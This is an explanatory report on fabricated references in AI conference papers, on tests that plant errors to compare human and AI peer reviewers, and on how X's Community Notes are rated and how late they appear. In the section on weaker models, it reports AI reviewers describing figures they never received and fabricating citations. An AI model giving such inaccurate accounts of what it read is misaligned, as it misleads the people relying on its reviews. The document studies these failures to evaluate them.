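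Openness did help in another way, since GPTZero could scan the ICLR papers only because they were public. It did so about a month before the conference announced its decisions, whereas it published its NeurIPS findings after the papers had been presented. ICLR thanked outsiders for identifying some of the problems and running large-scale analyses, and said its policy of publishing reviews had made this easier. The main benefit seems to have come from one outsider scanning hundreds of papers with software, rather than from many readers each looking at one.

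### What the checking tools get wrong

Russinovich and colleagues spent about four cents per paper in one large scan for fabricated citations. At that rate, scanning every paper that NeurIPS accepted would cost roughly $210. Sorting the results takes more work, because the tools also flag many real references.

Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were correct and 33 had problems, ranging from wrong details to sources that could not be found:

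| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Correct references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker, the tool that Russinovich and colleagues built, caught nearly all the problems but also flagged half of the correct references. At that rate, a paper with 39 genuine references would get about 20 false alarms. The test used only three documents, and 26 of the 33 problems were in one of them, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. But other teams had similar trouble. GPTZero's software flagged 90 of the 300 ICLR papers, and its staff confirmed 50 of them. Sakai and colleagues had to check 2,950 flagged papers by hand to confirm 295.

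Sakai and colleagues also found that the number of flagged references can help decide which papers to check first. When their software flagged four or more references in a paper, at least one was fabricated 77% of the time, compared with about 5% when it flagged only one. But two-thirds of the papers with confirmed fakes had only one or two flags, so an organiser who checked only the papers with the most flags would miss most of the affected papers.

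Databases can also be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 828 references in computing education papers where the cited authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. Of these, 229 were correct in the paper, and the error was in the publisher's digital copy of the reference.

A growing number of fabricated works also appear in Google Scholar, because it lists works that other papers cite even when it cannot find the works themselves. A reader who searches for a fake title may find an entry and conclude that the work is real. Zhao and colleagues' method has this weakness, since they accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it.

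Even a perfect tool of this kind would show only that a source exists. Zhao and colleagues think that citing real sources for claims they do not support is a more common problem, and much harder to detect. The false price trend in the Hawaiʻi electricity report was an error of this type.

### New rules in 2026

After GPTZero's findings, conferences began to scan papers themselves. BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations* reported that GPTZero was working with ICLR to check all 20,000 submissions before the decisions came out. ICLR (2026) says the automated check had a significant false positive rate, for example because it flagged non-English papers whose titles the authors had translated. At least three people therefore reviewed every paper with flagged references. ICLR desk-rejected papers with confirmed fake references and let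 the authors appeal. It desk-rejected 779 submissions in total but does not say how many were for fake references.

ACL's reviewers caught many fabricated references, and ACL desk-rejected those submissions. A final check before publication still found fabricated references in more than 100 accepted papers. ACL rejected these too, while acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans, and later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

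According to GPTZero, EMNLP uses the company's software to check every reference in every submission, and senior reviewers examine the references it flags. A single unverifiable reference can lead to desk rejection and may bar the authors from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* mentions that arXiv has also introduced penalties for AI-related errors. Badalova and Mayr cite a *Nature* report that researchers who use fabricated references face a ban.

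These checks catch fabricated citations before publication, which public review often fails to do. But the conferences run them on their own papers, so outsiders still need to test whether the checks work.

### Whether a false reference matters

The NeurIPS board took a milder view of the 53 papers, telling Goldman that their content was "not necessarily invalidated" even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models. For instance, an author might have given a model a rough description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

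At least one false reference was apparently meant to cite a real paper. "AutoSciDACT" contained a reference that its authors told GPTZero had been generated by mistake, and they named the paper they had meant to cite. A proof or an experiment can be sound even if a reference in the introduction is false.

A 2026 blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research*, mocked the board's reply in its title. Ansari argues that references are part of a paper's evidence because they show that earlier work established a claim and where readers can check it. A fabricated reference may also credit researchers with work they never did.

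A fake reference leaves a gap in a paper's argument if the argument relies on the cited result, but it matters little if it is one of five examples of related work. It may also be a sign of wider carelessness. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers were likely to be AI-generated or to have used AI heavily, though software that detects AI-written text often makes mistakes. The higher rate among arXiv's rejected manuscripts also suggests that fake references tend to come with other problems. A fake reference is a good reason to read the rest of the paper more carefully, but it does not show that the results are wrong.

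Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because an author may have copied a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model. They would rather give authors a tool for checking references before submission. Strict rules give authors a reason to use such a tool, but under EMNLP's rule, the AutoSciDACT authors could have lost two years of submissions over a mistake they corrected in one sentence.

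## Tests with planted errors: what human and AI reviewers find

GPTZero listed 100 fabricated citations that NeurIPS reviewers let through, but the list doesn't show what share of the errors in those papers the reviewers caught. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors a document contains, including those nobody has found. In a planted-error test, researchers therefore add the errors themselves and count how many the reviewers report.

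Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, explain why papers already known to be flawed work badly as tests of reviewers. Authors who withdraw a paper often do not specify the error, and critics on PubPeer can misunderstand what they criticise. A flawed paper may also contain errors that nobody has listed, and a reviewer who found one would get no credit.

### From insertion to scoring

Most planted-error tests follow similar steps:

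1. Researchers choose some papers. To test AI models they prefer recent ones, which the models are unlikely to have seen during training.
2. The researchers, or a language model working for them, edit each paper to add errors, and check that a reader could detect them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gives the example of a method that makes a program 2.25 times faster. The edit changes this to 2.5 in one place and leaves 2.25 in the results.
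3. Reviewers receive the edited paper without the list of errors and write a review.
4. A judge compares each review with the list. In the stricter tests, an error counts as found only if the review identifies both where it is and what is wrong. The judges used to be people, but in recent tests they are mostly language models, and people check a sample of their decisions.
5. In some tests the reviewers also get an unedited copy, and the judge counts their false complaints about it, to expose reviewers who flag everything.

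A reviewer's score depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers, but AI models solved the first version of the test immediately, and Litvak had to make the errors harder to find. A reviewer who finds 70% of the errors in one test may therefore be no better than one who finds 30% in another. Nobody knows which test is closer to real reviewing, because nobody knows what mix of errors real papers contain. These tests also don't measure how well reviewers judge a study's originality or importance, because there is no answer key for those judgments.

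### Human reviewers at the BMJ

The main evidence on human reviewers comes from a trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal, described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) added nine major and five minor errors to each of three published reports of medical trials. Just over 600 of the journal's reviewers agreed to take part. They were unpaid, knew the papers were part of a study, and had three weeks for each review. Two researchers then counted the major errors reported in each review without knowing who had written it.

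Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. The averages for the other two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. A typical reviewer found about 30% of the major errors, which matches the median for software inspections. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, so chance can't explain such a low average.

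Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to the treatments it compares. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had spotted the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection.

Some reviewers may have seen more errors than they reported. Times Higher Education published a letter from a reviewer in an earlier BMJ test, in which none of 300 reviewers spotted more than five of eight planted errors. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if asked. A low count from such a reviewer does not mean that the journal would have published the paper. But this can explain low counts only among reviewers who recommended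 rejection, and the others found even fewer errors.

The trial mainly tested whether training helps. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a package of exercises to do at home, and a third got no training. On the second paper, the untrained group found 2.13 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the home-study group 3.14. About six months later, on the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant. More than 80% of the people in each trained group had expected their reviews to improve.

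Newer human tests are scarce. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers trials up to April 2022 and found only one that measured error detection, apparently the BMJ's. Some other studies point the same way:

- NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites a study in which 260 readers of a clinical trial report missed 95% of its 39 discrepancies.
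- *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a finding that peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the places where trial reports left out information they should have included.
- EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment with 210 reviewers, who read one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version where it had made no difference, which suggests that they check a disappointing result more carefully than a welcome one.

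The human baseline is therefore more than twenty years old and comes from one kind of medical study.

### A hundred errors in psychology papers

For the harder version of the test, Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. Some were wrong statements, but many of the best ones were deletions, such as removing the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. Litvak then ran the papers through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and through two commercial reviewing tools.

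The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. All the systems together found 93. Litvak found that running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from combining different systems.

The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak deleted the authors' statements that they had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. Without those statements, a careful reader would wonder whether the authors had tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

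GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. Of the about 51 comments per paper, roughly seven matched a planted error. The other 44 may have identified real flaws in the original paper, expressed matters of taste or been false positives, and Litvak did not check which. The reviews cost 30 cents per paper, but someone would still have to read 51 comments and decide which to act on. Litvak also did not check all 100 planted errors by hand, so a few may not be real errors.

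### Errors of different types and severity

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a larger test that measured false positives too. They used 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and planted 357 errors of four types and three levels of severity:

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Abstract and main text differ in the second decimal place | Two digits swapped | Percentages add up to more than 100 |
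| Mathematics | Wrong sign on a minor term | Wrong operation | Units that make no sense |
| Citations | A slightly misquoted value | A method credited to a paper that did not use it | The opposite of what the cited paper concluded |
| General | A typo | Methods and results disagree | Abstract contradicts the main text |

Each edited copy contained four errors, one of each type. In the citation errors, the cited papers existed but did not support the claims.

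The researchers tested twelve AI systems. One was their own, called Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, runs calculations in code, and always downloads the cited papers to compare them with the text. Another was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which could also run code and download papers but could choose whether to do so. They ran Claude Code and the ordinary models both with a one-sentence request for a referee report and with 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table shows some of the detection rates, with astrophysics first and machine learning second:

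| System | Numbers | Mathematics | Citations | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 80%, 91% | 74%, 78% | 47%, 53% | 82%, 84% | 71%, 77% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 80%, 91% | 76%, 91% | 18%, 58% | 73%, 84% | 61%, 81% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 91%, 87% | 71%, 71% | 27%, 60% | 56%, 76% | 61%, 73% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 42%, 42% | 19%, 24% | 9%, 16% | 44%, 56% | 29%, 34% |
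| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 13%, 4% | 2%, 11% | 4%, 0% | 27%, 29% | 12%, 11% |

Citation errors were the hardest type for most systems. A reviewer can find a wrong percentage by comparing two parts of the same paper, but must know or read a cited source to find that it has been misrepresented. Skepthical had a large lead on astrophysics papers because it was required to download cited papers. Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did. The lead disappeared on machine learning papers, probably because the models' training had covered more of that literature. Results for policy documents that cite obscure local reports would probably be closer to those for astrophysics.

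The instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Claude Code's detection rate on the astrophysics papers more than doubled when it was given the long instructions instead of the one-sentence request. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 programs to check calculations, while with the short request it read each paper and replied. A member of the public who pastes a report into a chatbot and asks for a review may therefore get a much worse check than the same model could provide with detailed instructions.

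More severe errors were generally easier to find, but the choice of system mattered more than severity. The three strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtle errors. The two weakest, small models trained specifically on conference reviews, found less than 5% of even the blatant ones.

The researchers have an interest in Skepthical doing well, but they fixed its design before the astrophysics papers appeared, and they published all their data. They report that GPT-5.5, with a shorter version of the instructions, came within two percentage points of Skepthical in both fields. Language models did the judging, and Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check the detection results for only one paper.

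### Weaker models and inflated scores

Alharbi's audit, published in August 2026, found much lower detection rates. Two models reviewed 55 ICLR submissions containing 145 planted errors and found 12.1% of the errors. Telling the models to also check each paper's numbers and figures against each other raised this to 22.2%. Under the ordinary instructions, neither model detected any of the errors that reversed a trend, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the paper's tables showed it rising.

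The models also scored 165 unedited submissions from 1 to 10. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances an average of 6.8. The models scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2 when they read only the text, so their scores were almost useless for telling good papers from bad. When Alharbi added the figures, the scores rose and the models found fewer errors. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the model had never received.

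The two models in Alharbi's audit, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, date from late 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than the best ones in the other 2026 tests. Alharbi's conclusion that current models are unsuitable for scoring or screening papers is therefore too broad. The audit is better evidence of what can happen when a journal or a member of the public uses an old or cheap model, whose reviews may look as thorough as a better model's.

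The best models have probably improved quickly, but the tests are too different to measure the improvement. In late 2025, Xi and colleagues tested five leading models on 713 errors that each undermined a central claim of a paper. GPT-5 did best, locating 39.1% of them when allowed ten guesses per paper.

### False positives

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave each system the unedited papers and measured the share of its complaints that were clearly false. The share was below 10% for most systems; the exceptions were the two small specialised models. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 astrophysics papers, of which about three were clearly false. The judges confirmed the others or considered them ambiguous, so the unedited papers evidently already contained errors.

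Complaints about mathematics were far less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. This is a problem for public review, because a reader who cannot check an equation has no way to tell whether a model's complaint about it is correct.

People have found a higher rate of false positives than the model judges did. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker from GPT-5 and themselves examined 316 of its complaints about published AI papers. They confirmed 263 (83%), so about one in six was wrong. More than half of the checker's complaints concern mathematics, which may explain some of the difference.

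Many of the false positives came from converting PDFs to text. In one paper the conversion lost a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as a mistake. A person can dismiss this kind of false positive in seconds by looking at the original page. Others take more knowledge to dismiss, such as when the checker flagged an author's use of *Z* for something the field usually calls *p*.

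### Counting the errors in published papers

Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR, all of which had passed peer review. It reported an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, such as wrong formulas or tables that disagree with the text, and found at least one mistake in 99% of them.

That average includes false positives and leaves out the mistakes that the checker missed. To estimate how many it missed, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. The two rates allow a rough correction:

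4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper

The first step removes the false positives, and the second adds the missed mistakes. The result is only as accurate as the two rates. The 83% comes from papers where the checker had reported something serious, and the 60% applies only if planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones.

Most of the mistakes were minor, but Bianchi and colleagues judged 86 of the 263 confirmed ones substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a reader. In a paper that ICLR accepted in 2020, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

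The average number of mistakes found per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer papers have more room for mistakes, but the researchers still found a rise when they checked only the first ten pages. They suspect the field's rapid growth and tight deadlines are the cause. The study does not show whether AI-written text contributed.

### AI reviews at a real conference

AAAI, another large AI conference, tried AI reviewing on its real submissions in 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewer. It generated all the reviews in less than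 a day, at under $1 each, using credits donated by OpenAI.

Authors and reviewers could then rate the reviews on a scale from −2 to +2. In their 5,834 responses, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. They also considered AI reviews more likely to contain technical errors (by 0.22 points) and to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38 points). In written comments, they mentioned misread equations and tables, excessive length, and poor judgement of whether a paper was new or important.

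These are the opinions of people who chose to answer. Authors, who may resent a human reviewer's criticism, favoured the AI reviews more strongly than the reviewers did. Raters also cannot know about errors that everyone missed.

Biswas and colleagues therefore also ran a planted-error test, with 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64% of the errors, while the same kind of model given a single request found 43%. The full system found 76% of the errors in technical correctness but only 45% of the errors about a paper's significance. The stage that looked specifically at significance had found 53% of the latter, so the system lost some correct criticisms while writing its final review.

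The AI reviews seem to have had little influence. Only 14% of the reviewers who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 56% said it had not. The others were neutral.

### Whether people and models find different errors

None of these tests gave the same edited papers to both people and models. The BMJ reviewers' 30% can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 71%, because the papers, the fields and the difficulty of the errors were all different. The BMJ's reviewers could also stop once they had found enough to reject a paper, while GPT-5.5 produced dozens of comments on each one.

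The AAAI survey is a fairer comparison, because people and the AI system reviewed the same papers. Of the reviewers who answered, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns that a person would have struggled to find, and 21% disagreed. But 49% agreed that it overlooked points that a person would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

Individual cases also suggest that human and AI reviewers find different problems. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist credits an AI reviewer with noticing a physiologically impossible heart rate, which appeared because the authors had put numbers in the wrong order. Another notes that only an AI reviewer questioned why a paper described a device as both unprotected and coated. On a third paper, an AI reviewer and a human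 reviewer each found a labelling error that the other did not report.

Models seem best at comparing every number and statement in a paper with every other, which few volunteers have time to do. People still seem better at judging whether a study, or a criticism of it, matters. Models and people are both bad at noticing missing information, which requires knowing what a paper should contain. Medical journals have checklists for this, but according to Cochrane, emailing reviewers a reminder to use them probably made little or no difference to how complete the papers were.

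## Community Notes on X: how a note gets shown, and how late

The volunteers who write Community Notes can get a correction displayed directly beneath a post on X if the raters agree. Referees of research papers instead send their criticisms to authors and editors, who decide what to do about them.

The results also matter for other platforms. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its third-party fact-checkers in the United States with a system built on X's open-source algorithm. TikTok and YouTube have tried similar systems.

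### From post to display

To join Community Notes, a person must have used X for at least six months, have a verified phone number and have no recent violations of X's rules. New contributors can only rate other people's notes. They gain points when their rating matches the note's eventual status, and can write notes once they have 5 points, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026). The points system teaches newcomers what a successful note looks like, but it rewards them for guessing how others will rate.

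Suppose someone posts a photo of a flooded street as news, and a contributor recognises it as five years old. The contributor marks the post as misleading and writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. At first, only other contributors can see the note. They rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and its status stays at Needs More Ratings until the algorithm finds enough agreement to change it to Helpful or Not Helpful. Ordinary users see only Helpful notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful and about five to become Not Helpful.

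Under the rules that X published in March 2025, every note that qualifies as Helpful waits at least 30 minutes before appearing, while more ratings come in. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will later lose its Helpful status. The delay is meant to stop notes from appearing briefly and then vanishing.

### The bridging algorithm

When the program began as a pilot in January 2021, the platform displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings. Contributors tended to favour notes by people on their own side, so popularity was a poor guide to quality. The platform therefore adopted a bridging algorithm, which selects notes based on agreement between people whose past ratings differ.

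*Community Notes by X*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the mathematics. The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. It then models the rating that person *u* gives to note *n* as a sum of four terms:

rating ≈ *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is an overall mean, the same for every rating.
- *i*ᵤ, the rater's intercept, is higher for people who rate notes generously.
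- *i*ₙ, the note's intercept, is how helpful people find the note once the other terms have been taken into account.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite ways.

According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), X's algorithm infers contributors' views entirely from how they have rated other notes. It uses no explicit information about those views, such as whether someone is on the left or the right. The algorithm assigns similar factors to people who often rate the same notes alike.

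The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier for intercepts than for viewpoint factors, so if shared viewpoint can explain a note's popularity, that popularity adds little to the note's intercept. A note normally becomes Helpful if its intercept reaches 0.40.

For example, suppose *μ* is 0.3 and all raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0). Ninety raters lean left, with a factor of −1, and ten lean right, with a factor of +1. Everyone on the left rates note A as helpful, and everyone on the right rates it as not helpful. On each side, 60% rate note B as helpful and 40% rate it as somewhat helpful.

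| | Left's average rating | Right's average rating | Average of all 100 | *f*ₙ | *i*ₙ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.20 | No |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |

For note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for those on the right, which matches their ratings. Note A has the higher average only because the left has more raters. Its intercept depends on the midpoint between the two sides, so another thousand enthusiastic raters on the left would not raise it.

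The two sides don't have to be equally keen. With these numbers a note passes if the midpoint is at least 0.7, so if the left is unanimous, the right's average has to be at least 0.4. (The example ignores the penalty, which would lower both intercepts a little. X also runs several variants of the model and some extra checks.)

The formula has no term for whether a note is true, so accuracy depends on the raters, who may not open the links. An accurate note about a disputed election can get the same ratings as note A and fail for the same reason. The most annotated post that Mohammadi and colleagues found was Donald Trump's mugshot, which he posted in August 2023 with the words "Election Interference". Contributors wrote 90 notes on it, and none became Helpful.

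### The notes that never appear

Contributors wrote about 1.6 million notes in the program's first four years. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 8.3% reached Helpful status, 87.7% were still in Needs More Ratings, and raters had rejected the other 4%. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) analysed 1.76 million notes up to March 2025 and also found that more than 90% had never reached the public.

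These figures make the system look worse than it is, because X shouldn't display most of the proposed notes. Several people often write notes on the same post, and some notes only argue that the post needs no correction. A fairer measure is how many posts with at least one proposed note had one displayed at some point, which was 13.55%. This share still counts some posts that weren't misleading, and it leaves out misleading posts that nobody wrote a note on.

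One reason for the low share is a shortage of raters. DDIA found that the number of people writing notes in English more than doubled in 2024, while the number of ratings per month stayed roughly flat for two years (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, a submission to Meta's Oversight Board). By early 2025, 17% of English notes had no ratings, though some were probably only days old. In June 2026, 54% of the notes in Needs More Ratings had fewer than the ten ratings a note effectively needs.

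More raters would not be enough, however. Miller and colleagues also examined human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already received a verdict. Only 10.4% were rated Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful. The other 80% had enough ratings for a verdict but not enough agreement among raters.

Some good notes fail for lack of agreement. The full version of *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) describes a review of notes about the 2024 US elections by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. ISD analysts examined the 25 proposed notes with the most votes and considered 11 accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had displayed only two. They also found that about half of the displayed notes in a larger sample were about soft news, such as entertainment. Notes about conspiracy theories mostly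 dealt with fringe beliefs like a flat earth, and less often with claims of a stolen election.

### Fifteen hours or fourteen days

Estimates of how long a note takes to appear differ enormously, mainly because they measure different things:

| Source | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Publication of the post | Display of the note | 15.6 hours (median) |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Writing of the note | Helpful status | 26 hours (average) |
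| DDIA | Writing of the note | Definite publication | 14 days (average) |

The 26-hour average is longer than the 15.6-hour median, even though its clock starts later, because a few very slow notes can raise an average a lot. If nine notes each take 10 hours and a tenth takes 30 days, the median is 10 hours and the average is 81.

DDIA's figure probably also has a different end point. A note can gain and lose Helpful status several times before X fixes the status, normally two weeks after someone writes the note. DDIA's average of 14 days until "definite" publication looks very much like that deadline. Readers would have seen most of these notes long before then, so DDIA's conclusion that notes take two weeks to counter a false post is too pessimistic.

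For a reader, the best measure of delay is the time from the post to the displayed note. The best recent estimate is 15.6 hours, for English-language posts from March 2024 to March 2025. An earlier study found a median of 14.3 hours in data from December 2022 to 2023. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the delay may have grown, but the difference is small and the samples were not the same. In November 2025, after criticism that notes were too slow, X began piloting a new way to combine ratings. Its effect on the delay isn't known yet.

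### How much notes reduce the spread of a post

Displaying a note on a post greatly reduces how often people repost it. In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues examined 40,078 posts on which contributors had proposed notes between March and June 2023. They estimated how each post with a visible note would have spread without it by combining data from similar posts that had none. After the note appeared, people reposted the post 46% less than this estimate.

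Over a post's whole life, notes reduced reposts by only about 12%, because a note cannot undo earlier reposts. Mohammadi and colleagues report that another study, by Thomas Renault and colleagues, found that a note nearly halves reposts but takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Halving the last fifth of a post's spread reduces the total by about 10%, which helps explain the small overall reduction.

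Yuwei Chuai and colleagues estimated a larger effect, a 62% reduction in the spread of misleading posts. They also found that a note roughly doubles the odds that the author deletes the post. But they too found that notes come late. Only 13.5% of the notes that would become Helpful were in place when posts had reached half of their eventual spread.

Notes have a much smaller effect on misinformation across the whole platform than on a single post. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) compared engagement before and after the program expanded, and found no statistically significant reduction in retweets or likes. The researchers suggested the delay as a plausible explanation, and low coverage is another. If 13.55% of posts with a proposed note get a visible one, and each of those loses 12% of its reposts, total reposts across all posts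 with a proposed note fall by about 1.6%. The true figure may be higher, since popular posts probably attract more raters, but an effect of this size would be hard to detect.

X points out that the PNAS data are old. Its *コミュニティノートのアップデート* ("Community Notes Update"), a document on the website of Japan's communications ministry, lists features added since 2023, including a way for users to request notes and a faster process called Lightning Notes. These may have helped with some posts, but the median of 15.6 hours comes from 2024 and early 2025, and both features were available for at least part of that period.

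### Hurricanes Helene and Milton

In the autumn of 2024, two hurricanes hit the southeastern United States within two weeks. False claims about the storms and the relief effort spread widely on X, and some encouraged people to refuse help from relief agencies or ignore their instructions. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up a web page to answer the rumours.

De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 high-engagement posts with false or harmful claims about the hurricanes. Together, the posts had over 111 million views. Only five had a visible note, and the median time from post to note was 46 hours, three times the usual delay. The median is rough because it is based on only five notes, but a correction that arrives after two days is of little use to someone deciding whether to evacuate or accept help.

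X displayed a note on five of the 50 posts. About half of the other 45 had at least one proposed note that hadn't received enough helpful ratings, so contributors had written notes on roughly 27 posts in all. Nobody had proposed a note on the remaining 22 or so. More writers could have helped only with those posts.

After the attempt to assassinate Trump on July 13, 2024, just over 20% of a sample of 50 popular posts with false claims about the gunman's identity received a visible note. Only about 15% of the rest had a proposed note, so no one had proposed a note for most of the posts in the sample.

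The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2025), a campaign group, later examined misleading posts about extreme weather on several platforms. The Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 and Hurricane Helene were the most common subjects. Of 100 such posts on X, 99 had no fact-check or Community Note. This is worse than ISD's result, but each group chose which posts to examine, so the difference doesn't show that notes became rarer.

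A note can disappear after X has displayed it. An influencer with more than 100,000 followers claimed that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event", received a note, and urged followers to vote it down. Within an hour the note had received a surge of unhelpful ratings, and X removed it. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a similar case, in which a note reached Helpful status about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and it lost that status after about a day. The journal's researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and another.

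X has since extended its detection of coordinated rating. Social Media Today reports that the algorithm now treats coordinated ratings, whether for or against a note, as if they came from one user. X itself says only that suspicious ratings will not count towards making a note Helpful, which would stop a group from promoting its own notes but not necessarily from blocking someone else's.

### Notes on AI-generated images, video and text

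Contributors often write notes to flag fake pictures and videos. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, found that 82,076 posts received a Helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025, and that 6,024 of them (7.3%) had a note describing the content as AI-generated. The share has probably risen since. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied about 150,000 notes on images and videos up to January 2026, including notes that X never displayed. They classified 16% of the image notes and 13% of the video notes as being about AI-generated material, and found that the number of such notes was growing, especially for video.

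Contributors are slower to respond to AI-generated material than to real pictures with false captions, but raters agree about it more often:

| | First note proposed (median hours after the post) | Posts where raters reached a verdict on a note |
|---|---|---|
| Images with false captions | 9.4 | 28% |
| AI-generated images | 11.7 | 31% |
| Videos with false captions | 9.1 | 30% |
| AI-generated videos | 11.3 | 36% |

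Notes on AI-generated videos also received favourable verdicts more often. People on both sides may find it easier to agree on whether a video is synthetic than on whether a politician's claim is misleading, because the question is narrower and contributors can sometimes point to visible flaws in the video.

Chrysidis and colleagues conclude that the community corrects AI-generated material swiftly once someone has flagged it. They base this on how many notes a post needed before raters reached a verdict (an average of 1.26 for AI-generated videos, against about 1.4 for the others), not on how many hours it took. The table gives only the hours until someone proposed a note. Readers saw the notes later than that, but neither study reports how much later.

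The extra two hours could matter because AI-generated posts spread unusually widely. Among posts with proposed notes, AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common in the most popular 1% as in the whole sample, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. X can automatically attach a note to other posts with the same image or video, so contributors don't have to correct every copy.

The accuracy of these notes is harder to judge, because neither study independently established which pictures were AI-generated. Drolsbach and colleagues relied on what the notes said. Chrysidis and colleagues combined the notes with a language model's judgement, and a manual check of 600 cases mostly agreed with the result, but people can misjudge pictures too. Some contributors cite a reply from Grok or ChatGPT as their evidence that a picture is fake. This is weak evidence because Chrysidis and colleagues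 found that both specialised detectors and general models got worse at recognising AI-generated images as image generators improved.

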